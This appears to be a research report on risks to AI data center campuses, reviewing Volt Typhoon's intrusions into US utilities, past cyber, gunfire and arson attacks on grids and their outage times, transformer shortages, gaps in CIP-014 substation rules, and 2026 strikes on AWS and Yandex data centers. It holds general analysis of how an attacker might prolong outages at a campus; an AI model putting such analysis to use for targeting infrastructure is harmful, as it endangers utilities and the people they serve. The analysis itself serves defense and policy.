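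QTFY's purpose seems to have been spying. Damon Rouse of Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, told Cybersecurity Dive that it was "a classic espionage campaign" and that his team had seen no destructive components. The advisory contains slight evidence of a destructive purpose. In June 2025, a company that did business with QTFY's employer bid for projects at China's National University of Defense Technology, including work on detecting vulnerabilities in power systems. But this was only a bid, and a country can look for such vulnerabilities to fix its own grid.

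### Silent Train

Two months later, Black Lotus Labs published *Silent Train* (Lumen, 2026), which describes a covert relay system that Volt Typhoon has used since at least November 2023. The group was therefore already replacing the KV botnet before the FBI disrupted it, and it relied on the new system more heavily afterward. It keeps changing the hijacked devices in the system. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, told Kapko (*Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, 2026) that this leaves no single network for the authorities to take down.

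Lumen has notified hundreds of victims over three years, including energy and water companies, telecommunications providers, defense contractors, government bodies, universities, railways and emergency services. The number of electric utilities the group entered cannot be inferred from that total, and Horka warned that his team's observations are incomplete. In *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, DiMolfetta (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the campaign also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

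Accounts of both QTFY and Silent Train mention the Energy Department. That doesn't show they are one operation, since several groups of hackers could target a department that large. Lumen investigated both but attributes only Silent Train to Volt Typhoon, and it contrasts Silent Train with shared relay networks of the kind QTFY ran. The two could still serve the same parts of the Chinese government, but the published accounts don't connect Volt Typhoon to QTFY's tools.

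Horka told Kapko that sessions lasted about four hours on average, much less than the Littleton case might suggest. Zetter (2026) reports in *Silent Train* that the hackers often leave a network within hours or minutes and erase their traces. But even a short visit can give them lasting access if they steal passwords that let them return. How long an intruder stays in a network is therefore only a rough measure of the danger, and a utility that finds no intruder today may still be vulnerable.

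Zetter is also skeptical of how officials have described the group. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, called it and other Chinese state hackers the "defining threat of our generation". For years, officials and researchers called its methods extremely sophisticated but provided little evidence. The new research supplies some of that evidence by documenting the group's patience and skill at hiding, but neither shows that the group could operate a power grid's controls or sustain a blackout.

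The researchers agree with officials that the group is preparing for a conflict over Taiwan, but Horka told Zetter that he considers the campaign a mixture of espionage and preparation. His team had seen the hackers take documents about military operations and network structures, along with passwords for long-term access. An April 2026 advisory from CISA and its foreign partners also emphasized espionage, warning that groups such as Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon use hijacked devices to spy and steal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

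Spying and preparing for sabotage are hard to tell apart from outside, because both require an intruder to get in, stay hidden and learn how the network works. The difference becomes visible only when the intruder starts to change something, and by then a warning may come too late.

### From an office network to a blackout

A utility's office network handles email, billing and planning. Its operators control breakers and other grid equipment through operational technology, which utilities normally keep on a separate network. An intruder in the office network still has to get into the operational one, which is harder at some utilities than at others. Companies that run the main transmission grid must follow cybersecurity standards, but many small local utilities don't have to.

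An intruder who reaches the controls must understand what they do. Utilities arrange their equipment differently, and engineers plan the transmission grid to keep working after the loss of any single line or transformer. Switching off one piece of equipment might therefore have no effect on customers, or affect the wrong ones. The intruder would also have to avoid alerting operators who watch the same equipment all day. Documents like those the hackers sought in Littleton would make this work easier, but they go out of date as a utility rebuilds its network.

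Even then, operators can often end the blackout by disconnecting the affected computers and sending crews to work the equipment by hand. To keep the power off for days, an attacker would have to obstruct this work, repeat the attack or cause lasting physical damage. Hackers have caused blackouts in Ukraine, but that doesn't show that another group could do the same to a different grid.

An attacker trying to disrupt an AI campus would also need its backup power to fall short. Controlling a town utility's local lines might not affect the largest campuses, because they tend to connect directly to the transmission grid.

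The public evidence places Volt Typhoon mostly at the beginning of this sequence, with a few signs of further progress. In the February 2024 advisory, CISA, NSA and FBI reported one confirmed case in which the hackers had moved into a control system and could have reached a second. The agencies did not report that the hackers had operated the equipment, and they published too little about the case to show how much damage was possible.

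The agencies also gave examples of what such access could allow, including interference with energy and water controls and with server-room air conditioning. The air conditioning example is the closest these official findings come to an attack on data center cooling. However, it was only a possibility, and it concerned the kinds of infrastructure organizations that the group had entered. Losing air conditioning in an ordinary server room would also differ from losing the large liquid-cooling plant at an AI campus.

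There appears to be no public evidence that Volt Typhoon has tried to prevent manual recovery at an American utility, though a hidden intruder has no reason to try until the attack begins. Any estimate of how long a Volt Typhoon blackout would last therefore has to come from other attacks on grids.

### Did the hackers choose utilities because of AI?

There appears to be no public evidence that Volt Typhoon chose any utility because it supplied an AI data center. Officials and researchers explain the targets by their military value. The Record says the intrusions on Guam and near other US bases were meant to slow the movement of American forces, and Lumen emphasizes communications, logistics and defense in the Indo-Pacific.

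The early timing also makes an AI motive unlikely. The group was active by mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and the five-year footholds the agencies found in early 2024 would date from around 2019. Gigawatt AI campuses didn't exist then, so whoever first chose these targets probably didn't have such campuses in mind. The timing doesn't count against an AI motive for Silent Train, which has operated throughout the current building boom.

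Lumen found that the group's most frequent targets were in Hawaii, California and Texas. California is home to several leading AI companies and Texas has the Stargate campus in Abilene, but both states would probably rank high whatever the group's purpose, because they are the two most populous and have large numbers of every kind of organization it attacks. Hawaii is more informative, because it is small, has no giant AI campus and houses the headquarters of US forces in the Indo-Pacific. Indiana, where Amazon built the New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, and Tennessee, where xAI built Colossus, are not among the top three.

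This is a weak test. Lumen doesn't publish the names of the utilities it notified, so outsiders can't check whether any of them serves an AI campus. If a few were targeted because they serve one, those intrusions could easily go unnoticed among hundreds of others. Better evidence would be a pattern of attacks on utilities whose main distinction was a large AI customer, or thefts of documents about how such a customer connects to the grid. Officials may have unreleased evidence of this kind, but there is no basis for assuming they do.

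QTFY's record gives a little more support to the idea that Chinese hackers are interested in advanced technology. Its targets included the three Energy Department laboratories and a US semiconductor company, where an attempted intrusion in February 2024 failed. Lumen told The Hacker News that the group especially favored research communities as targets. But research organizations have secrets worth stealing, and hackers who want those secrets are more likely to break in than to attack the electricity supply.

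Hackers who gained access for one purpose could still use it for another. A utility that Volt Typhoon entered because of a nearby military base might later connect a large AI campus, and the Chinese government could then decide that the campus mattered more. In a war over Taiwan, an attack meant to delay American forces might also cut power to AI companies by accident. Krejsa's prediction that Beijing's interest in the grid will grow may prove right.

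The existing access would help such a campaign, though perhaps only a little. Utilities change passwords, replace equipment and expel the intruders they find, and old network maps don't show a substation built last year for a new customer. The hackers would have to learn how the particular campus receives its power and how much load its backup can carry, and the data center's owner would hold much of that information rather than the utility.

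The more practical worry for the owner is that it can't monitor the utility's network. Littleton's managers learned about intruders in their own systems only when the FBI called. An AI company that buys power from a utility might first learn of an intrusion when its supply fails, unless the two have agreed to share warnings.

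## Past attacks on power grids and how long the outages lasted

In the attacks listed below, hackers left customers without power for a few hours at most. Gunfire and arson caused outages of about four days, and Russia's bombing of Ukraine has caused recurring outages.

| Attack | Means | Who lost power | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Cyber | About 225,000 customers | Nearly 6 hours |
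| Kyiv, December 2016 | Cyber | An estimated 100,000 to 200,000 people | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Poland, December 2025 | Cyber | No customers reported | Short stoppage at one plant |
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | Gunfire | No major blackout | 27 days to repair the substation |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | Gunfire | More than 45,000 customers | About 4 days |
| Berlin, January 2026 | Arson | About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses | About 4 days |
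| Ukraine, fall 2026 | Missiles and drones | More than 600,000 people in one region on November 8 | Usually hours, but with repeated cuts |

A "customer" is a household or business with its own account, so the number of people affected is higher. The outage times run until nearly everyone had power again, and many customers got it back sooner.

### Blackouts caused by hackers

On December 23, 2015, hackers attacked three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within half an hour of each other. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that 225,000 customers lost power and attributes the attack to the Russian state. According to ExecutiveGov, the US Department of Homeland Security said the outage lasted nearly six hours. American investigators relied on interviews with the companies' staff and couldn't review the technical evidence themselves, but the separate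 accounts supported each other.

Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack* summarizes a joint study by NERC's information-sharing center and SANS, a security training organization, which found that the hackers had begun studying the network about six months before the attack. They erased some of the companies' computers, apparently to slow the recovery. The companies restored power within hours, but they were still operating under constraints when the American team wrote its report.

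The attack on Kyiv a year later caused a shorter outage. The head of Ukrenergo, the national grid company, said staff quickly switched the affected equipment to manual control and began restoring power 30 minutes later. They finished within an hour and a quarter, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016). BBC's *Ukraine power cut 'was cyber-attack'* reports that the outage cut about a fifth of the city's electricity consumption for that time of night. Tucker's *Ukrainian Power Company "99% Certain" Blackout Result of Cyber Attack* estimates that it affected 100,000 to 200,000 people.

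On December 29, 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. The attack came during a spell of snow and freezing weather. The farms lost contact with the local grid operator but kept generating, and security software blocked the attack on the heating plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, disclosed that a second, smaller plant was also attacked in December. That attack briefly stopped a steam turbine, but the staff kept heat flowing to the plant's 50,000 users.

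SecurityWeek reported that CERT Polska considers the attacks purely destructive and that several experts blamed hackers linked to Russia's secret services. The hackers had spent a long time inside the large heating plant's network and had stolen sensitive operating information, much as Volt Typhoon did in Littleton. Long access didn't guarantee a blackout. But the second attack wasn't publicly known for more than seven months, so other attacks may well be missing from the public record.

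There is one report of a longer stoppage. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, cites an August story in The Telegraph that Iranian-backed hackers broke into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. The wider electricity supply was not affected, presumably because other plants made up the difference. A data center that relied on one plant of its own might lose power in a similar shutdown. It is still unknown what type of plant it was, or whether the hackers stopped it or the owner shut it down as a precaution.

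### Blackouts caused by physical damage

Physical attacks can cause longer outages than hacking because burned cables and damaged transformers need repair crews and spare parts, while a breaker opened by hackers can simply be closed again. In Moore County, North Carolina, someone shot at two Duke Energy substations at about 7 p.m. on Saturday, December 3, 2022. More than 45,000 homes and businesses lost electricity, according to the North Carolina Department of Public Safety (2022). Duke finished its repairs the following Wednesday, and almost every household had power by 5 p.m., according to WFDD's *Power restored to North Carolina county affected by shooting* (2022).

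Jim Robb, the chief executive of NERC, told federal regulators in April 2023 that the loss of the two substations had forced five undamaged ones to shut down. He gave a slightly lower total of about 42,000 customers without power.

Arsonists burned power cables in southwest Berlin on January 3, 2026. The outage was the city's longest since 1945, according to *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026) by OSW, a Warsaw research institute. The grid company, Stromnetz Berlin, rerouted power to about 7,000 households by 3:30 the next morning, according to its *after the fire* (2026). Most of the others had to wait for repairs. The company's *Power supply restored to more households and businesses* (2026) reports that 24,700 households still had no power at midday on January 6. Crews reconnected the last of them on January 7, a day ahead of schedule, using a temporary repair.

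By a rough calculation, the arson attack in Berlin caused more customer-hours of outage than the 2015 attack in Ukraine, the best-known cyberattack on a grid. It affected a fifth as many customers, but many of them were without power for days. If all 225,000 Ukrainian customers lost power for six hours, they lost 1.35 million customer-hours in total. By midday on January 6, at least 24,700 Berlin households had been without power for 60 hours, or about 1.5 million household-hours, not counting households reconnected earlier.

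Heavy damage doesn't always cause a blackout. At Metcalf in April 2013, attackers shot at 17 transformers that serve Silicon Valley and caused $15 million of damage, according to Reliamag's *NERC CIP Compliance Guide for Electric Utilities*. Grid operators prevented a major blackout by rerouting power and asking local power plants to generate more, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2014 that the repairs took 27 days. Without enough capacity on other routes, part of Silicon Valley might have lacked reliable power for much of that time.

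Robb said that NERC's information-sharing center received almost 1,700 reports of physical security incidents in 2022, about 10 percent more than in 2021, and that most of the incidents had no effect on the grid. Many were vandalism or tampering, so they are weak evidence of what a prepared state could do.

### Repeated bombing in Ukraine

Russia has the resources to strike again after each repair. Ukraine's energy ministry counts more than 1,000 strikes on the country's energy sector since September, many on substations, according to ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026). Four regions have each suffered more than 100 strikes.

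The outages caused by Russian strikes in Ukraine change from day to day. On November 8, the power company DTEK said that more than 600,000 people in the Dnipropetrovsk region had lost electricity, and a mayor in the Kharkiv region reported that nearly 250,000 customers there had no power. DTEK added that repeated attacks were complicating its repairs (CBS News, *Hundreds of thousands left without power in Ukraine after Russian strikes*, 2026). Five days later, the grid operator kept all-day blackouts in place in parts of the country (Zoria, *Ukraine’s grid operator kept all-day blackouts in parts of the country*, 2026).

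For most Ukrainians, though, an outage still lasts hours. The grid operator cuts off areas in turn to save power for essential facilities, so a family may have electricity for only a few hours a day without having one long blackout. Restoration times are not very informative here, because the next strike may undo the repair. Oleksandr Danylyuk, an associate fellow at the British defense institute RUSI, told ABC News that the attacks are overwhelming the country's ability to repair the damage.

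An attacker might need a campaign like Russia's against Ukraine's power grid to keep an AI campus offline for months. Russia can wage that campaign because the two countries are already at war. The United States or China would have to start a war, or something very close to one, to do the same to the other.

### Why transformers set the upper limit

The longest possible outage after a single attack depends mainly on the part that takes longest to replace, usually a large transformer. Crews can often splice a cable or route power around a broken line within days, but few factories make large transformers, which are heavy and built to order for a particular place on the grid.

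*24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) reports that buyers typically waited 7 to 14 months for a transformer before the pandemic. The wait is now well over 24 months in most major markets and approaches 36 to 48 months for some specialized units. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* cites a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects power plants to the grid. The consultancy PwC estimated waits of up to four years for high-capacity units (pv magazine, May 2026).

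Substation transformers are in short supply partly because of data centers. American demand for them rose 116 percent between 2019 and 2025, and Wood Mackenzie estimated that supply would fall 30 percent short of demand in 2025. Manufacturers have committed almost $2 billion to new or larger North American factories since 2023. One in Charlotte should open in early 2027, and another in Virginia is due to become the country's largest by 2028.

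Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, disputes the shortage. He told POWER that he could deliver a standard substation unit within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the drawings, and that utilities wait longer because they buy only from familiar suppliers. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and POWER notes that his claim is hard to verify. Even on his estimate, a damaged site would wait more than a year for a new unit.

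None of the attacks in the table left customers without power for anywhere near that long. Utilities repaired what they could, rerouted power or used spare equipment. Robb told regulators that some utilities can restore service quickly with spares or mobile substations, but that others are less able to. He called for more standard designs so that equipment would be easier to exchange.

American utilities also share spare transformers through voluntary programs, which the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* described in the years after the Metcalf attack. There appears to be no current public count of how many large transformers these programs hold, or how many would fit the substations that serve AI campuses, where a spare of the wrong voltage or size may be useless.

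A federal order issued in August 2026 could affect the supply of replacement equipment. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) responds to the danger that foreign actors will exploit weaknesses in the grid. It lets the Energy Department restrict some foreign equipment but doesn't ban all of it, and the department has 120 days to write any rules it needs, according to Fox Business' *Trump order could force US utilities to replace foreign power equipment*. Strict rules might make hidden access harder, but they might also lengthen the wait for replacements after an attack, at least until the new factories open.

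### Whether AI makes larger attacks possible

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an AI-assisted attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage. The paper, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, puts this at about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

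The Ukrainian figures support this. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times the 1.35 million customer-hours lost in Ukraine in 2015. If each Ukrainian customer represents two or three people, the ratio is about 5,000.

GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make a large-scale cyberattack on the grid possible. The main constraint is operational capacity, because the attacker would have to combine many skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) compares the feared blackouts with those that hurricanes cause and also concludes that such an attack would be extremely difficult.

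According to GovAI, some states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside open conflict, so it is unclear how much AI would add to the danger from them. AI that let much less skilled attackers carry one out would probably create worse risks elsewhere. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards, and that attacks causing $10 billion of damage, which look qualitatively easier, may be a more useful threshold.

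An attack on one AI campus would be far smaller than either. If the largest campus costs about $39 billion and its owner spreads that cost over five years, a week of idleness wastes roughly $150 million. The attacker would need to black out one customer rather than a third of the country, so the difficulty of coordinating hundreds of attacks does little to protect that campus. That difficulty would matter much more to a state trying to stop all of a rival's leading AI projects at once.

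Some evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is already helping people attack utilities. In August, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device involved in a series of attacks on American water systems. Specialists told Sabin that AI hasn't fundamentally changed how hackers get in, but that it reduces the time and expertise they need to understand unfamiliar industrial equipment. Previously, a hacker might have had to buy the equipment or read its manuals.

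The known damage was limited. Some towns saw changes in water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior Energy Department official, said that expanding the grid to keep up with the AI race gives adversaries more to attack. As of that March interview, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid.

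In these attacks, AI reduced the need for specialist knowledge, which is only part of what GovAI means by operational capacity. An attacker would still have to plan, time and sustain operations against many organizations. That constraint would weaken if AI agents could take over much of this work too, but there is no evidence that they did so in the 2026 cases.

### What American rules require of substation owners

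The Metcalf attack led American regulators to make physical security mandatory at some substations. FERC, the federal energy regulator, approved a standard called CIP-014 in November 2014, and it took effect the following January. Owners of covered substations must assess whether losing one could destabilize the wider grid. If it could, they must study the threats to that site and carry out a plan to protect it.

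The standard is meant for the most important parts of the grid. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), it applies to owners of equipment that operates at 500 kilovolts or more and of some substations between 200 and 499 kilovolts. Only the substations that the risk assessment identifies as critical need a security plan.

Several kinds of facility therefore fall outside it:

- Substations on local distribution networks, which state regulators oversee.
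- Transmission substations whose loss would black out an area without destabilizing the wider grid.
- Protected areas of nuclear plants, which have security plans under separate nuclear rules, as NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025) sets out.

A substation that a data center company owns itself would probably be outside the standard too, because the duties fall on transmission companies.

The Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Physical Security* reports that the substations attacked near Tacoma, Washington, and in Moore County had little physical security. By contrast, at least one site in a foiled plot around Baltimore reportedly had protective walls.

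In December 2022, FERC asked NERC whether the standard should cover more sites and whether every transmission substation should have a minimum level of protection. Robb answered no to both, at least for the time being. He argued that losing the other substations could cause only local outages and that protection is expensive, with utilities reporting spending $10 million to $15 million on substation security. He also pointed out that utilities can do more than the standard requires.

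CIP-014-4, a revision that NERC's board adopted in June 2026, keeps the same coverage. According to Ontario's grid operator, IESO, in *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), it requires owners to assess risk more consistently and consider what happens if an attack also affects nearby facilities. In July, NERC asked FERC to approve the revision. The cyber rules, by contrast, have expanded. In March, FERC approved a standard for facilities that matter little individually, because a coordinated attack on many of them could do much more harm.

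The owner of a large AI campus has good reason to pay for protection whether or not the rules require it. Even if protecting one substation cost the full $15 million, that would be less than 0.05% of the cost of the largest campus.

### What a regional blackout reveals about one campus

The record is most useful for judging how quickly a utility can restore power. If a hacker leaves the equipment intact, the outage is more likely to last hours than weeks. A campus with enough fuel and generators to carry its full load might keep working through an outage like the one in Kyiv. A campus without backup power for its AI chips would be down for at least as long as the outage, and probably longer, since cooling and computers also have to restart.

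Past outages caused by physical damage are harder to apply to AI data centers, because a large campus needs so much power. Even if each of Moore County's 45,000 customers had drawn 3 kilowatts, more than twice what an average American home uses, they would have needed only about 135 MW. The largest AI campus may need around 1,240 MW. A mobile substation or rerouting through neighboring lines can restore power to a town but still supply far too little for a campus.

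But the campus has advantages that a town lacks. It may have more than one line from the grid, and its owner can afford to keep spare transformers of the right type. It can also run some of its chips on a reduced supply, whereas a hospital has less choice about what to switch off. Accidental substation failures also give some evidence of how such sites cope, since the loss of power is the same whatever caused it.

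How long a customer goes without power also depends on the order in which the grid company reconnects people. The Berlin grid company had reconnected all 74 affected care homes by January 6, when almost 25,000 households were still waiting. A government might prioritize an AI campus for national security reasons, or cut it off to free a gigawatt for homes.

None of the attackers in these cases is known to have chosen a target to stop an AI cluster, and those who attacked Moore County and Berlin didn't return to undo the repairs. A state trying to slow down a rival's AI could keep a campus offline for much longer than four days by attacking again after repairs, but each new attack would give investigators more evidence and the victim's government more reason to retaliate.

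## Strikes on data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia in 2026

Attacks on grids show how quickly a utility can restore power. Three wartime campaigns in 2026 provide some evidence of what happens when an attacker strikes the data center itself. Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March, Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers in September, and Ukraine hit three sites belonging to Yandex, one of Russia's largest internet companies, in October.

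| Strikes | What stopped | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE, March | Two of three groups of data centers | Data in one group lost for good; work on the other two continuing in September |
| Amazon, Bahrain, March and April | The whole region | All data held only there lost; next update due in early 2027 |
| Ukraine, September | At least six data centers damaged, some shut down | No overall figure |
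| Yandex, October 8–11 | Two sites, and part of a third | Key functions back in three weeks; up to six months for new equipment |

Companies often restored services long before they repaired the damaged sites, because they could move the work elsewhere. The owner of a very large AI cluster may not be able to do this.

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones, so that a failure in one zone shouldn't stop the others. On the afternoon of March 1, "objects" struck a data center in one of the UAE region's three zones and started a fire, according to an AWS statement quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The fire department then shut off power to the building and its generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to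 turn it back on.

Backup power can't prevent an outage when firefighters need the power off, as they did here. AWS didn't report that the grid or the generators had failed.

By the next morning a second zone had also lost power. *Increased Error Rates* (2026), the outage monitor IsDown's copy of AWS's status messages, records the effects. AWS designed its main storage service to survive the loss of any one zone, and it kept working after the first zone failed. After the second failure, customers often couldn't store or retrieve data, and for a time nobody could start new virtual servers anywhere in the region, even in the zone still running.

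On March 3, AWS confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE facilities directly and that another had struck close to a facility in Bahrain. The company reported structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. It is unclear how much of the later data loss came from water rather than fire or impact. Water may matter a great deal, because it can ruin servers that would survive an ordinary power cut.

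In Bahrain, the trouble also began as a "localized power issue" in one zone, according to AWS messages copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). AWS said recovery would require repairs to "facilities, cooling and power systems", safety checks, and coordination with local authorities.

On March 2 the company first expected the UAE outage to last several more hours, and later that day at least another day. By April 30 it expected recovery to take several months, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a log kept by a database company that runs its service on AWS. Early estimates after physical damage deserve little trust because the owner may not have been able to inspect the building properly.

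A second zone failed in April, taking AWS's Bahrain region completely offline (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one particular UAE zone. It said the damage in Bahrain was more than its backup design could withstand. Work continued on the other two UAE zones.

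By then, most customers had restarted their operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, AWS said (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). MongoDB told its customers in March that those with copies in unaffected regions might notice little or no impact. Customers whose data was only in Bahrain could not recover it, and by April 1 they couldn't move their workloads out either.

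Average repair times calculated from status labels will be too short, because some of these outages were marked as resolved while they were still going on. Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on April 21, after 50 days, although the region was still down. MongoDB marked its notice as resolved in September, but explained that the problem was continuing and that it only wanted to tidy its status page.

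### Ukrainian data centers and Yandex

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers in September, claiming that they supported Ukraine's armed forces. Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, reports that strikes late that month damaged at least six and forced some facilities to shut down completely. An attack on September 23 cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Russia also hit telecommunications networks, so the outage doesn't measure the damage to data centers alone.

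Kyiv described its strikes on Yandex as a response to these attacks, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). They came in quick succession:

- **October 8:** The site at Sasovo shut down. Yandex moved its work to other sites, but warned cloud customers that they might be unable to add capacity. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70 percent of normal.
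- **October 9:** Drones knocked out several modules of the site at Kaluga.
- **October 11:** The site at Vladimir shut down, and Yandex Cloud went into emergency mode.

Yandex regularly practiced switching off one of its six data centers and shifting the load to the other five, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. If the six were equal in size, losing one would increase the load on each of the others by 20 percent, losing two by 50 percent, and losing three by 100 percent. By October 11 Yandex's loss was somewhere between two and three data centers, much more than it had prepared for. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, said that emergency mode meant the company had "run out of spare capacity".

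The strikes disrupted banks, shops, news sites and a glucose-monitoring service for people with diabetes, and Russians had trouble ordering taxis, making payments and reading email. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) found disruption in at least six countries. After the second strike, Yandex arranged for three competitors to help take on its affected cloud customers. By October 14, operators had moved critical services to backup sites but had not yet restored the damaged equipment, according to Antipov's *Минцифры готовит резервный аэродром для серверов. Яндекс спасают всей отраслью* (2026).

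Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services by October 29, three weeks after the first strike, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). Its engineers were still working on the remaining functions in November, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026).

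On November 10, Yandex said that it had restored access to 97.16 percent of customer data in its cloud and that the other 2.84 percent was lost. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex blamed critical equipment damage and customers' lack of backups on its platform, and said that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. The company put recovery at 99.99 percent for Yandex Disk, its file storage service, in early December, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

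Replacing the hardware will take longer. The Insider reports that the newspaper Kommersant cited an industry source who expected deliveries of replacement equipment to take up to six months, until around April 2027. Market participants thought it nearly impossible to obtain large numbers of servers before the end of 2026. Some of this delay is specific to Russia, which has to buy foreign equipment through several channels because it can't simply order from the usual suppliers. An American company would find it easier to buy servers, but it might wait more than six months for a large transformer.

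Yandex's three supercomputers provide the closest evidence of how strikes affect AI clusters. All three were at the sites Ukraine hit, and Yandex used them to train AI models, among other things. It had moved them to a new location by late October, so at least some of the hardware seems to have survived, but it is unclear how much was damaged or whether the machines are running again. They were also tiny compared with a gigawatt campus, whose chips would be far harder to rehouse.

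### Why they hit the data centers themselves

None of the three states appears to have been trying to slow a rival's AI research. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military, Russia gave a similar reason for its strikes in Ukraine, and Ukraine was retaliating. The data center at Sasovo may not have been the intended target, because it shares a site with a machine-tool factory that has ties to Russia's defense sector.

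Their choice of target is still relevant to the idea that outside electricity and cooling supplies are easier to attack. Once a state is willing to use drones openly, it can find a data center about as easily as the substation that serves it. A direct hit can also destroy computers and data. Yandex permanently lost data because equipment was damaged. If Ukraine had only cut the electricity, the company would probably have recovered that data when the power returned.

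Supply failures can shut down data centers. In March 2025, an accident at a grid substation took down one of Yandex's data centers, as Data Center Dynamics' *Yandex data center experienced major outage caused by support substation* reports. Russia had been bombing Ukraine's power grid for years before it attacked data centers directly. The direct attacks suggest that blackouts had not disrupted the data centers enough, though Russia may simply have wanted to destroy equipment or put pressure on internet companies.

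This evidence counts against the broad claim that attacking power and cooling is always the easiest way to stop a data center. It counts much less against the narrower claim that attacking them is easier than breaking in, because bombing the building is a third option that only some attackers have. Ukraine seems to have tried breaking in too, by hacking. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) notes that in 2024, hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed a data center used by the Russian military and by energy and telecommunications companies. If this is true, hackers can also do lasting damage, but attackers have a reason to exaggerate.

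### Whether power or cooling caused the shutdowns

Nearly every account of these shutdowns mentions power, but that doesn't by itself show that the electricity supply was attacked. At the first UAE site, the fire department switched the power off. AWS attributed the second UAE outage and the one in Bahrain to localized power issues before it confirmed the drone strikes. Yandex acknowledged a "power outage" at Sasovo without mentioning drones. Companies may prefer this wording because it is accurate but incomplete, and lets them avoid discussing an attack.

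Two federal information systems failed after the October 11 strike, and Rosselkhoznadzor, Russia's agricultural watchdog, blamed a power outage in the Vladimir Region. The wider grid may have failed, or only the data center may have lost power. The watchdog runs neither, so its account isn't enough to tell which.

Bahrain is the most suggestive case because the drone struck near the facility and the zone lost power. This could mean that the drone damaged equipment outside the computer halls, but AWS mentioned only "physical impacts" to its infrastructure. It didn't say which equipment failed first or whether the drone missed its target.

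There is even less evidence about cooling. AWS listed cooling systems among the things it had to repair, but neither AWS nor Yandex said that overheating had forced a shutdown. Chips stop producing heat when a building loses all its power, so cooling may have mattered more for restarting than for the failure.

Some researchers and operators see the supporting equipment as a weakness. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that disabling key power or cooling equipment can take a large cluster offline, but the only attack it describes, Iran's, doesn't isolate the effect of losing that equipment. According to Kommersant's sources, some Russian operators are already strengthening the defenses around their outdoor engineering equipment. These operators presumably know their own sites well, but they may also be protecting this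 equipment because it is cheaper to shield than a whole building.

### Applying these cases to an AI campus

Most of the affected sites ran ordinary cloud services, though two of the Yandex sites also handled AI work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Losing customers' files does serious damage to a cloud service, but its workloads are fairly easy to move piece by piece. A small business can restart on a few rented servers in another country, whereas an AI developer that has lost tens of thousands of linked chips has to find a similar number elsewhere, when demand already exceeds supply.

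Data loss should worry AI developers less, because they can keep checkpoints and training data at a second site, as careful AWS and Yandex customers did with their files. A developer that had done this would lose computing time and hardware in a strike, but not the model.

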